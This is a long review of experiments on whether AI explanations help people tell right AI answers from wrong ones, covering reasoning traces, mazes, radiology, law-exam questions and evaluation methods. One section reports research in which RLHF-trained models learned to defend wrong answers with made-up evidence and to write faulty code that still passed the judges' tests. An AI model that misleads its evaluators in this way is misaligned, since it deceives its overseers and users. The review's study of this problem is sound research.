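People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The reported figures imply that about 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with about 56% of the others. How helpful people found a trace was therefore only a weak indicator of whether the answer was correct, and they relied on it far too heavily.

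Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. Their accuracy varied as follows:

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
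| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments on both sides help most when people are not confident of solving a problem, but this holds only for the middle column. The study was designed around problems that people said they could not solve, and on those, reasoning traces had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9%, against 45.9% for arguments on both sides).

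People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with arguments on both sides. Some of them may have abandoned a right answer after reading an argument against it. However, splitting groups of 25 three ways leaves few judgements in each cell, so none of these rankings is reliable. The first column also differs from the others because only people who said they knew the answer had to give their own before seeing the AI's.

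### Training for approval

Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided justifications are persuasive because developers train models to satisfy people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people giving feedback can't tell a correct response from a convincing one, this training could teach the model to be convincing.

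Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Human judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training barely improved correctness, but judges accepted many more wrong outputs afterwards:

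| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests in place of a reward model | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the first model supported wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. The second wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and still passed the tests that judges wrote.

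In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and asked whether the training had been realistic. In the question-answering task, the training setup cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model could seldom learn to answer correctly. The reward model never received the passages and so could not identify correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tried this only with the general reward model and did not repeat the human part of the study.

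They attribute the whole effect to the missing text, but one of their own checks is evidence against this. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something else they had changed must also have contributed.

The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that omitting the passage was realistic because people who supervise a model often have no time to read long documents. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to defend wrong answers convincingly when its grader can't see the relevant text, but weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

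Two later studies also give the approval hypothesis little support, though neither measured whether people accept more wrong answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that, on average, people rewarded a model only slightly for validating what they said. The effect was often largest when the user deserved agreement, and in one collection people often preferred the less validating response. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's text shifted people's attitudes. Training on examples of persuasive writing increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences added 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

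## Cases in which explanations improved decisions

In most experiments so far, users could not easily check the answer that an explanation supported. Explanations have helped more when mistakes in them were easy to see. The clearest example comes from mazes, where people accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers when they could see the route behind each one. Radiologists and students answering law-exam questions also made better decisions when given explanations, although the radiologists improved partly because the advice itself was better.

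### Mazes and routes that cross a wall

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people mazes measuring 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests.

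Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it highlighted on the maze. The route was valid when the AI was right and went through a wall when it was wrong, so participants who saw the route could spot a wrong answer by following it.

Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. The AI made mistakes during practice too, so people could learn what a false route looked like. They got no feedback during the test.

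In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On large mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The estimated difference was 1.74, apparently in log-odds, with a 95% probability that the true value lay between 0.89 and 2.76. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the route. People who saw the route were also more accurate on large mazes, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

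A second study added 170 people who received the route in words ("left, left, up, right, down") beside the maze. The words give the same information as the highlighted route, but the reader has to trace it step by step. On medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route. They did not differ detectably from people who saw no explanation.

The researchers then made the flaw even more obvious for another 31 people working on large mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted route stopped at the wall it crossed. For the other 15, it turned blue after the wall, and none of those 15 accepted any wrong answers. The result is striking, but the sample was tiny, with only about 45 chances to go wrong among them. The design is also an odd model for a product, because software that can colour the faulty part of its own route has already found the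 mistake, and its developers could have it withhold the answer instead.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results with a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or rely on the AI without checking, which takes almost no effort. In the model, people choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

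The researchers describe the model in words, but a simple formula captures the main idea. Let b be what a right answer is worth to the person and p the probability they give to the AI being right. Let q be their chance of ending up with the right answer if they check, and c the cost of the effort, in the same units as b. Checking is worthwhile when

(q − p) × b > c.

An explanation can help by reducing the effort of checking the AI's answer. Small mazes take little effort to check, so people check them with or without a highlighted route. Large mazes with written directions still take a lot of effort, and people don't bother. Highlighting the route on a large maze brings the effort of checking below the gain from it, and overreliance fell in that condition. Based on this model, the researchers had also expected a benefit on medium mazes, but they did not find one.

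A fourth study, with 114 people, varied the bonus b, paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. Someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and is sure that checking will reveal the right exit would gain an average of 0.2 cents per maze by checking at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. People accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the bonus was higher, and the highlighted route again reduced overreliance.

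The last study measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They repeatedly chose between working without an explanation for 100 credits and working with one for less. The lower payment changed after each choice to find the amount at which they had no preference. People valued explanations more when these saved more work. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, a difference of roughly two cents.

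### Effort and the signal of competence

Highlighted routes led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and written directions made no detectable difference. Buçinca and colleagues had suggested that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and don't read it closely. That alone would have led people to accept more wrong answers with either kind of explanation, so at least some people must have examined the routes.

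However, the maze tasks were poorly suited to testing whether explanations signal competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed cues that might affect trust. They gave the AI no name, called its answers suggestions and did not tell participants how accurate it was. In their pilots, details as small as a progress bar had changed the results. A list of directions through a maze is also unlikely to impress people the way a fluent paragraph does.

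The two accounts are also compatible, because they concern different parts of the formula. A signal of competence would raise p, the person's estimate of the probability that the AI is right. With a 50-cent bonus, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the value of checking from 10 cents to 2.5 cents. The same explanation could therefore make checking both easier and seemingly less necessary.

Without this kind of persuasion, p stays fixed, and the cost-benefit model can explain why an explanation fails to reduce overreliance, but not why people sometimes accept more wrong answers with an explanation than without one, as several earlier experiments found or suggested. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that the reviews Bansal and colleagues used were too easy for explanations to save effort, and that the law-exam arguments were too hard to check. Both suggestions are plausible, but they were made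 after the results were known, and neither experiment measured effort in a way that could confirm them.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Checking a medical explanation takes training, unlike checking whether a line crosses a wall. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

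One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The plain answer gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words. The step-by-step rationale explained, in about 189 words, how the evidence led to the diagnosis. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities from most to least likely, with a short justification for each.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step rationales were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer (0.3 to 14.2). The groups had only 23 to 30 people each, so the second gain could be anything from negligible to very large. Radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

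In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. The step-by-step rationale gave the diagnosis as a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and it discussed each finding separately, so a radiologist could check the finding against the case description and judge whether it supported that diagnosis.

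If radiologists did check the rationales in this way, they should have become better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. This is how often they followed right ones and overrode wrong ones:

| GPT-4's advice | Plain answer | Step-by-step rationale | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation: followed | 90.1% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation: followed | 81.2% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
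| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation: overridden | 75.0% | no such cases | 36.7% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation: overridden | 69.4% | 69.6% | 20.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but it helped only in comparison with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists overrode about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a rationale, no more than they did with the plain answer. The biggest improvement was in how often they followed correct diagnoses that came with incorrect explanations. That rate rose from 81.2% to 94.0%, although radiologists who were checking the reasons should have hesitated over those diagnoses.

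The advice also differed, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases (80%) when it reasoned this way and in 15 (75%) when it gave a plain answer. One more right diagnosis in 20 adds at most 5 points to a radiologist's score. Radiologists followed a little over 90% of such advice, so the realistic maximum is about 4.5 points, assuming none of them would have reached the diagnosis without it. If 30% would have, the extra case adds about 3 points. Better advice could therefore account for roughly half of the 7.2-point gain, and the rest is small compared with the uncertainty.

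The researchers tried to separate the effect of explanation style from that of correctness. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the rationales still did better than the plain answers (p = 0.016). When they used only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those cases was 89.6% with plain answers, 94.0% with rationales and 95.8% with differential diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support mattered most, but in those cases the format had changed the diagnosis or the correctness of its explanation, so they can't show the effect of style alone.

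The experiment is good evidence that radiologists decide better when GPT-4 has to reason step by step, but much weaker evidence that reading the steps helps them. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the experiment did not produce complementary performance. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so their opinions did not indicate which one had improved their decisions.

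### Law-exam questions with a reason for every option

Cohen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that written reasons can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave ten LSAT questions to 80 students with backgrounds in science and engineering, 20 in each of four groups. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly, and they paid the students for each correct answer.

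| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students' accuracy was 24 points higher with the model's rationales than with its bare answer. Of that gain, 16 points came from following more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Rationales that merely persuaded students would have led them to follow more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones. Correcting a wrong answer was demanding, because a student had to reject it and then pick the right one of the remaining three. Even with rationales, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

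They also scored higher than the AI, which scored 60%. This doesn't quite prove complementary performance, because no group worked without AI. But students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, so it would be surprising if students could have scored over 70% alone.

Cohen and colleagues' result conflicts less than it seems to with the 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that expert-written arguments did no better than a confidence score. Cohen and colleagues reused those arguments as their expert-written explanations, and the arguments again did fairly little, this time with a stronger model and different people. Students who saw them scored 7 points higher than students who saw only the answer, a difference the researchers do not report as significant. Students who saw a different kind of text, rationales written by ChatGPT-5, scored 17 points higher than those who saw the expert-written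 arguments.

The old arguments made wrong options sound as good as right ones. For the new rationales, the researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing its content and how it related to the question, and showed the output unedited. A student could then compare the options instead of judging a case for one of them. This may be why the rationales worked, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the two sets of texts also differed in authorship and probably in quality.

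The result needs repeating before anyone builds on it. The 2021 experiment had about five times as many people per group and twice as many questions. In the new one, everything about the AI's mistakes rests on four questions, and another four might have come with less revealing rationales. (The paper also gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for accuracy and for corrections, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The accuracy advantage is large enough to survive that.)

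The same researchers got quite different results with picture puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. They assigned 100 students to five groups, one of which worked without AI. Students who saw rationales written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, followed 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. This was the lowest correction rate among the groups with AI, though the differences fell just short of statistical significance. These students were no more accurate than those who saw only the model's answer.

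In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer but did not rise further after the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

### What a reader can check

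Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. That highlight doesn't let the reader verify the answer, even if it is faithful to the model.

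They sorted 29 earlier results by this standard. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification and there was no complementary performance. The other three showed complementary performance without verification, but people in those studies did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

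This pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. They also count a trivia study as a case of complementary performance, although an earlier paper they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues listed that study as not showing it.

Fok and Weld's idea nevertheless fits the mazes well, and it suggests why the new law-exam rationales worked. They imagine a maze with three exits and ask which has the shortest route. Seeing only the route to the recommended exit doesn't help much, because another route might be shorter. They predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest route to every exit. An LSAT question is similar because one option can look good until the reader considers the others, and ChatGPT-5's rationales covered all four options.

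Covering the alternatives is not enough to improve decisions. In GPT-4's differential diagnoses for the radiologists, the first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those seven, the right diagnosis was second on the list, but radiologists mostly followed the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. On the LSAT, the list was complete because one of the four options had to be right.

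An explanation can be hard to check even when people can see what it describes. Students had the picture puzzles on the screen, but they had to turn sentences about shapes back into shapes. Similarly, people with written directions had to trace them through the maze. The LSAT rationales were easier to compare with the question because both were in words.

An easy check can also fail to reveal the mistake. In the skin experiment, the explanation correctly described the mole as lopsided, but the mole was not a melanoma. Checking an explanation protects people only if wrong answers tend to come with explanations that fail the check. Vasconcelos and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing every false route through a wall. There is no such guarantee with a language model, which may support a wrong answer using only true statements.

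Evidence that people can inspect for themselves may be safer than an argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were true with the help of either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. Both made them more efficient without lowering their overall accuracy, but they missed more of the AI's errors when using the explanations. According to the researchers, this happened because the explanations recommended a decision, while the passages only supplied information.

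Explanations also helped in visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments that compared explainable AI with an opaque score. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Both groups did better with explainable AI. The participants were experts at the task and could look for the defect or lesion in the image themselves.

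People who can already do a task well gain less from explanations, as on the small mazes. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students who had passed a mathematics test to judge whether a model's answers to competition problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Language models that judged the same answers without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the working. The working helped judges that could follow a solution but had not worked one out themselves.

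This benefit may not grow as models improve. Zhu and colleagues used language models to judge answers from seven other models in mathematics and general knowledge. The justifications of the most accurate models tended to be among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Preference training had a similar effect in one small model. Judges who saw only its answers to school arithmetic problems accepted some wrong ones. Showing them the working exposed these mistakes 71.7% of the time before preference training and 60.2% afterwards.

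## How to test whether an explanation informs or only impresses

Experiments on explanations have produced different results partly because they leave out different comparisons. For example, the 2021 meal experiment had no recommendation-only group, and the study of colour-blind systems had no placebo explanations. A developer can include both comparisons in one experiment, but it needs far more AI mistakes than most published studies have used.

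### Three groups and a supply of known mistakes

Everyone in the experiment judges the same cases with the same AI answers, plus a confidence score if the real product shows one. The recommendation-only group sees nothing more, so the experiment can separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. A second group also sees a placebo explanation, and a third sees the explanation being tested. If the placebo group accepts more advice than the recommendation-only group, people are responding to the presence of something that looks like a reason. If results differ between the placebo and the real explanation, the content matters.

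A single empty sentence is a poor placebo for a language model's paragraph, because the two differ in length and tone as well as content. A visibly irrelevant placebo may put people off, as the boxes around trees did. A better placebo is fluent, accurate and on topic, but would fit any answer equally well. For a skin photograph, it could be a few true sentences about how moles and melanomas develop, followed by the diagnosis.

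The experimenter also has to know which AI answers are wrong, and a person must be able to catch some of the mistakes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern, from random errors. If all the errors are random and undetectable, people gain nothing by judging case by case, and should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites a related complaint by Jessica Hullman and others that in some studies of AI advice, even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out the right answer.

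The explanations of wrong answers should come from the same process that will produce explanations in the product. A researcher who makes them by hand, as in the maze experiments, also decides how easy the mistakes are to spot.

Evaluators then need to split the results by whether the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The researchers warn that the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

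### Sensitivity and bias

If R is the share of right answers that people accept and W is the share of wrong answers they accept, R minus W is only a rough measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, because it works badly near the ends of the scale. Someone who already accepts 95% of right answers can raise R by only 5 points. Anything that makes her more willing to take advice will mostly raise W, so she will seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

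Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by separating two things. It assumes that each answer strikes a person as more or less believable, and that she accepts every answer above some cut-off. Right answers seem more believable on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off:

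d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is 0, right and wrong answers look alike to the person. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting. An explanation that informs people should raise d′, while one that only persuades them should lower c and leave d′ about where it was. (The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, which is a convenient approximation.)

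Guo and colleagues, who made a similar distinction in their analysis of the LSAT data, argue that the usual definitions of appropriate reliance lack a proper statistical basis and can lead to contradictions.

### Counting only the disagreements

R and W include cases in which the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, because nobody can tell whether a person relied on an AI that merely confirmed her opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule. Participants answer first, see the advice and answer again, and two ratios summarise what they did when they disagreed with the AI:

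relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Ideally, both would be 100%.

In this invented example, each group makes 1,000 two-choice decisions with an AI that is right 800 times and wrong 200 times. People's first answers are right 70% of the time, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with. So people initially disagree with the AI 240 times when it is right and 140 times when it is wrong.

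| | Recommendation only | Placebo explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 800) | 680 (85%) | 728 (91%) | 680 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 200) | 102 (51%) | 130 (65%) | 82 (41%) |
| Final accuracy | 77.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Bias (c) | −0.53 | −0.86 | −0.40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 120 of 240 (50%) | 168 of 240 (70%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |
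| Relative self-reliance | 98 of 140 (70%) | 70 of 140 (50%) | 118 of 140 (84%) |

Both explanations raised accuracy by 2 points, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would call them equally good. But people given the placebo explanation followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They switched to right advice in 48 more cases and abandoned a right answer in 28 more. People given the real explanation followed right advice as often as before and rejected wrong advice in 20 more cases.

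The placebo column also shows why d′ is useful. The gap between R and W shrinks from 34 points to 26, but d′ hardly changes. Most of the apparent loss of discrimination arises because R was already high and had less room to rise.

Real explanations can produce a similar trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included example cases than with those based only on features. But relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with the examples than with no explanation. These ranges are wide, but the effects point in opposite directions, and a single accuracy score would have combined them.

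A drawback of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios is that they require people to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had people answer first, so much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance concerns people who had already committed to an answer. If a product shows its advice immediately, some participants should see it immediately too, and R, W, d′ and c can still be used for them.

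### Why ratings mislead

People's ratings of whether an explanation helped predict their behaviour only loosely, though ratings are much easier to collect than counts of how often people accept wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation.

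Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two shortcuts, ratings and proxy tasks, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. In a proxy task, people predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. The AI judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

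In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions equally well (64%) whether it explained them by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients. Most preferred the AI that showed similar meals (62%) and trusted it more (58%). Another 102 people then made the actual decisions, 65 of them with explanations. This time most preferred the AI that listed ingredients (63%) and trusted it more (65%). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals.

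People who made real decisions preferred the explanation that protected them less. The proxy task's scores showed no difference between the explanations, although the real decisions showed a large one. People doing the proxy task happened to prefer the better explanation, but nobody could have known that their preferences were a better guide than their scores without running the second experiment.

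The 2020 experiment included a recommendation-only group of 19 people, who were right 68% of the time. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, a significant difference. However, Buçinca and colleagues separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong only when comparing the two kinds of explanation, so it isn't clear how much of this gain came from persuasion. The experiment also had no placebo.

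They also found, by accident, that asking people to think aloud can distort a test. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud probably made them study the explanations more closely. Interviews and think-aloud sessions can help show why an explanation fails, but the experimenter should count acceptances from a separate group of people.

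A change in reliance may also have little to do with the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on the AI's advice. Explanations corrected neither the overestimation nor the under-reliance. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, but people who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately than before. Asking participants to estimate their own score takes a few seconds and helps an experimenter recognise when a change in reliance has more to do with how people judge themselves than with the AI.

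### Testing what people know about the system

Ratings of understanding are particularly suspect, because people often think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who used SHAP-based explanations like those in the car-price study.

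The system predicted the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with cells shaded red if their values raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could also load new requests or invent their own to see what the system would predict.

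In an online study, 107 people rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points:

| Stage | Mean self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system works | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five risk bands the system would choose for a borrower, and two asked which of three borrowers it would consider most or least risky. Guessing would produce 1.86 right answers on average, and participants averaged 2.66. By the end, 72% of them rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations.

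Another 40 people did a version of the study with a moderator present. They spent more than twice as long with the explanations, and their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write down how the system worked. The online participants mostly noticed nothing until they saw their scores. Someone who fills in a questionnaire after a quick look at a product is probably more like the online group.

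The experiment is good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. People rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the rating rose by only 0.42 afterward. A disappointing score on a hard test would also lower most people's self-ratings. To find out what the explanations contributed, Chromik and colleagues would have needed a group that took the same test without seeing any explanations.

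The three groups described above already allow that comparison. After making their decisions, all participants predict what the system will do on new cases, without seeing its answers or explanations. Some cases should involve a weakness that the experimenter knows about, such as a defect planted in the system, as in the study of colour-blind systems. The prediction test has to come last and be scored separately, because the fat-content experiment showed that how well people predict an AI cannot stand in for how well they do on real decisions.

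### How many mistakes an experiment needs

If each participant sees two AI mistakes, her overreliance score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A participant who generally accepts half of the AI's wrong answers has a one-in-four chance of accepting both and the same chance of accepting neither. Her score is therefore a very poor estimate of her general tendency, so the experiment has to combine results from many participants.

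To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from W₁ to W₂ at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [W₁(1 − W₁) + W₂(1 − W₂)] ÷ (W₂ − W₁)²

decisions on wrong AI answers. For a rise in overreliance from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560. For a rise from 50% to 70%, it is only about 90, which is why small studies can find large effects and little else.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but a person who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If the correlation between two such decisions by the same person is 0.2, a figure chosen here for illustration, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2 × (m − 1), where m is the number of mistakes each person meets:

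| AI mistakes per person | People needed per group | Decisions on wrong answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 940 | about 1,900 |
| 5 | about 560 | about 2,800 |
| 10 | about 440 | about 4,400 |
| 20 | about 375 | about 7,500 |

Showing each person ten mistakes instead of two more than halves the number of people needed, but showing more than ten helps little. Few experiments come close to these numbers. In the fat-content experiment, 65 people each saw three mistakes with each kind of explanation, giving 195 decisions per kind. That is enough to detect a difference of about 14 points, and the experiment found a difference of 15. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios need even larger samples because they use only the cases in which people first disagreed with the AI.

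If all participants see the same few AI mistakes, recruiting more people makes the result more precise for those mistakes but does not show whether it holds for others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, note that some studies estimated accuracy from 500 different images and others from as few as 15. Drawing each participant's mistakes at random from a large pool is safer.

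An experimenter can collect mistakes faster by making the AI wrong half the time, as several researchers have done. But people may notice and become warier than they would be with a product that is right nine times out of ten. Long sessions at a realistic error rate avoid this, but they bore participants and cost more. Experimenters who can't afford them should report the range of effects that the data allow, and should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that an explanation does no harm.

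### What pooled analyses find

Combining many small studies is another way to get enough data. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide up the work.

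Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared AI advice with and without explanations. Across 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in this comparison, explanations improved performance slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller. The type of explanation (feature weights, examples or altered cases) made no significant difference.

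Explanations may have more effect in some settings than in others. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, about 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Their overall loss of 0.23 combines a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. One team they cite tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%.

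Similarly, explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe. Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers behind that analysis and recorded whether participants had learned the right answer after each case. People who had explanations but no such feedback did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 standard deviations. People who had both did better by 0.30, although the plausible range, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

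The evidence for that idea is thin. Participants got feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, and none of those papers varied it experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The people who worked with Marvin got feedback after every answer, and they still did no better with explanations than without. Experimenters should either give feedback only if users of the real product will get it, or assign it at random and measure the difference.

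Opposite effects can also cancel within a single experiment. Consider a two-choice task in which the AI is right 80% of the time. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 20, their overall accuracy doesn't change. A pooled analysis of accuracy would count this as zero effect, the same as if nobody had read the explanation.

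## How to design an explanation interface

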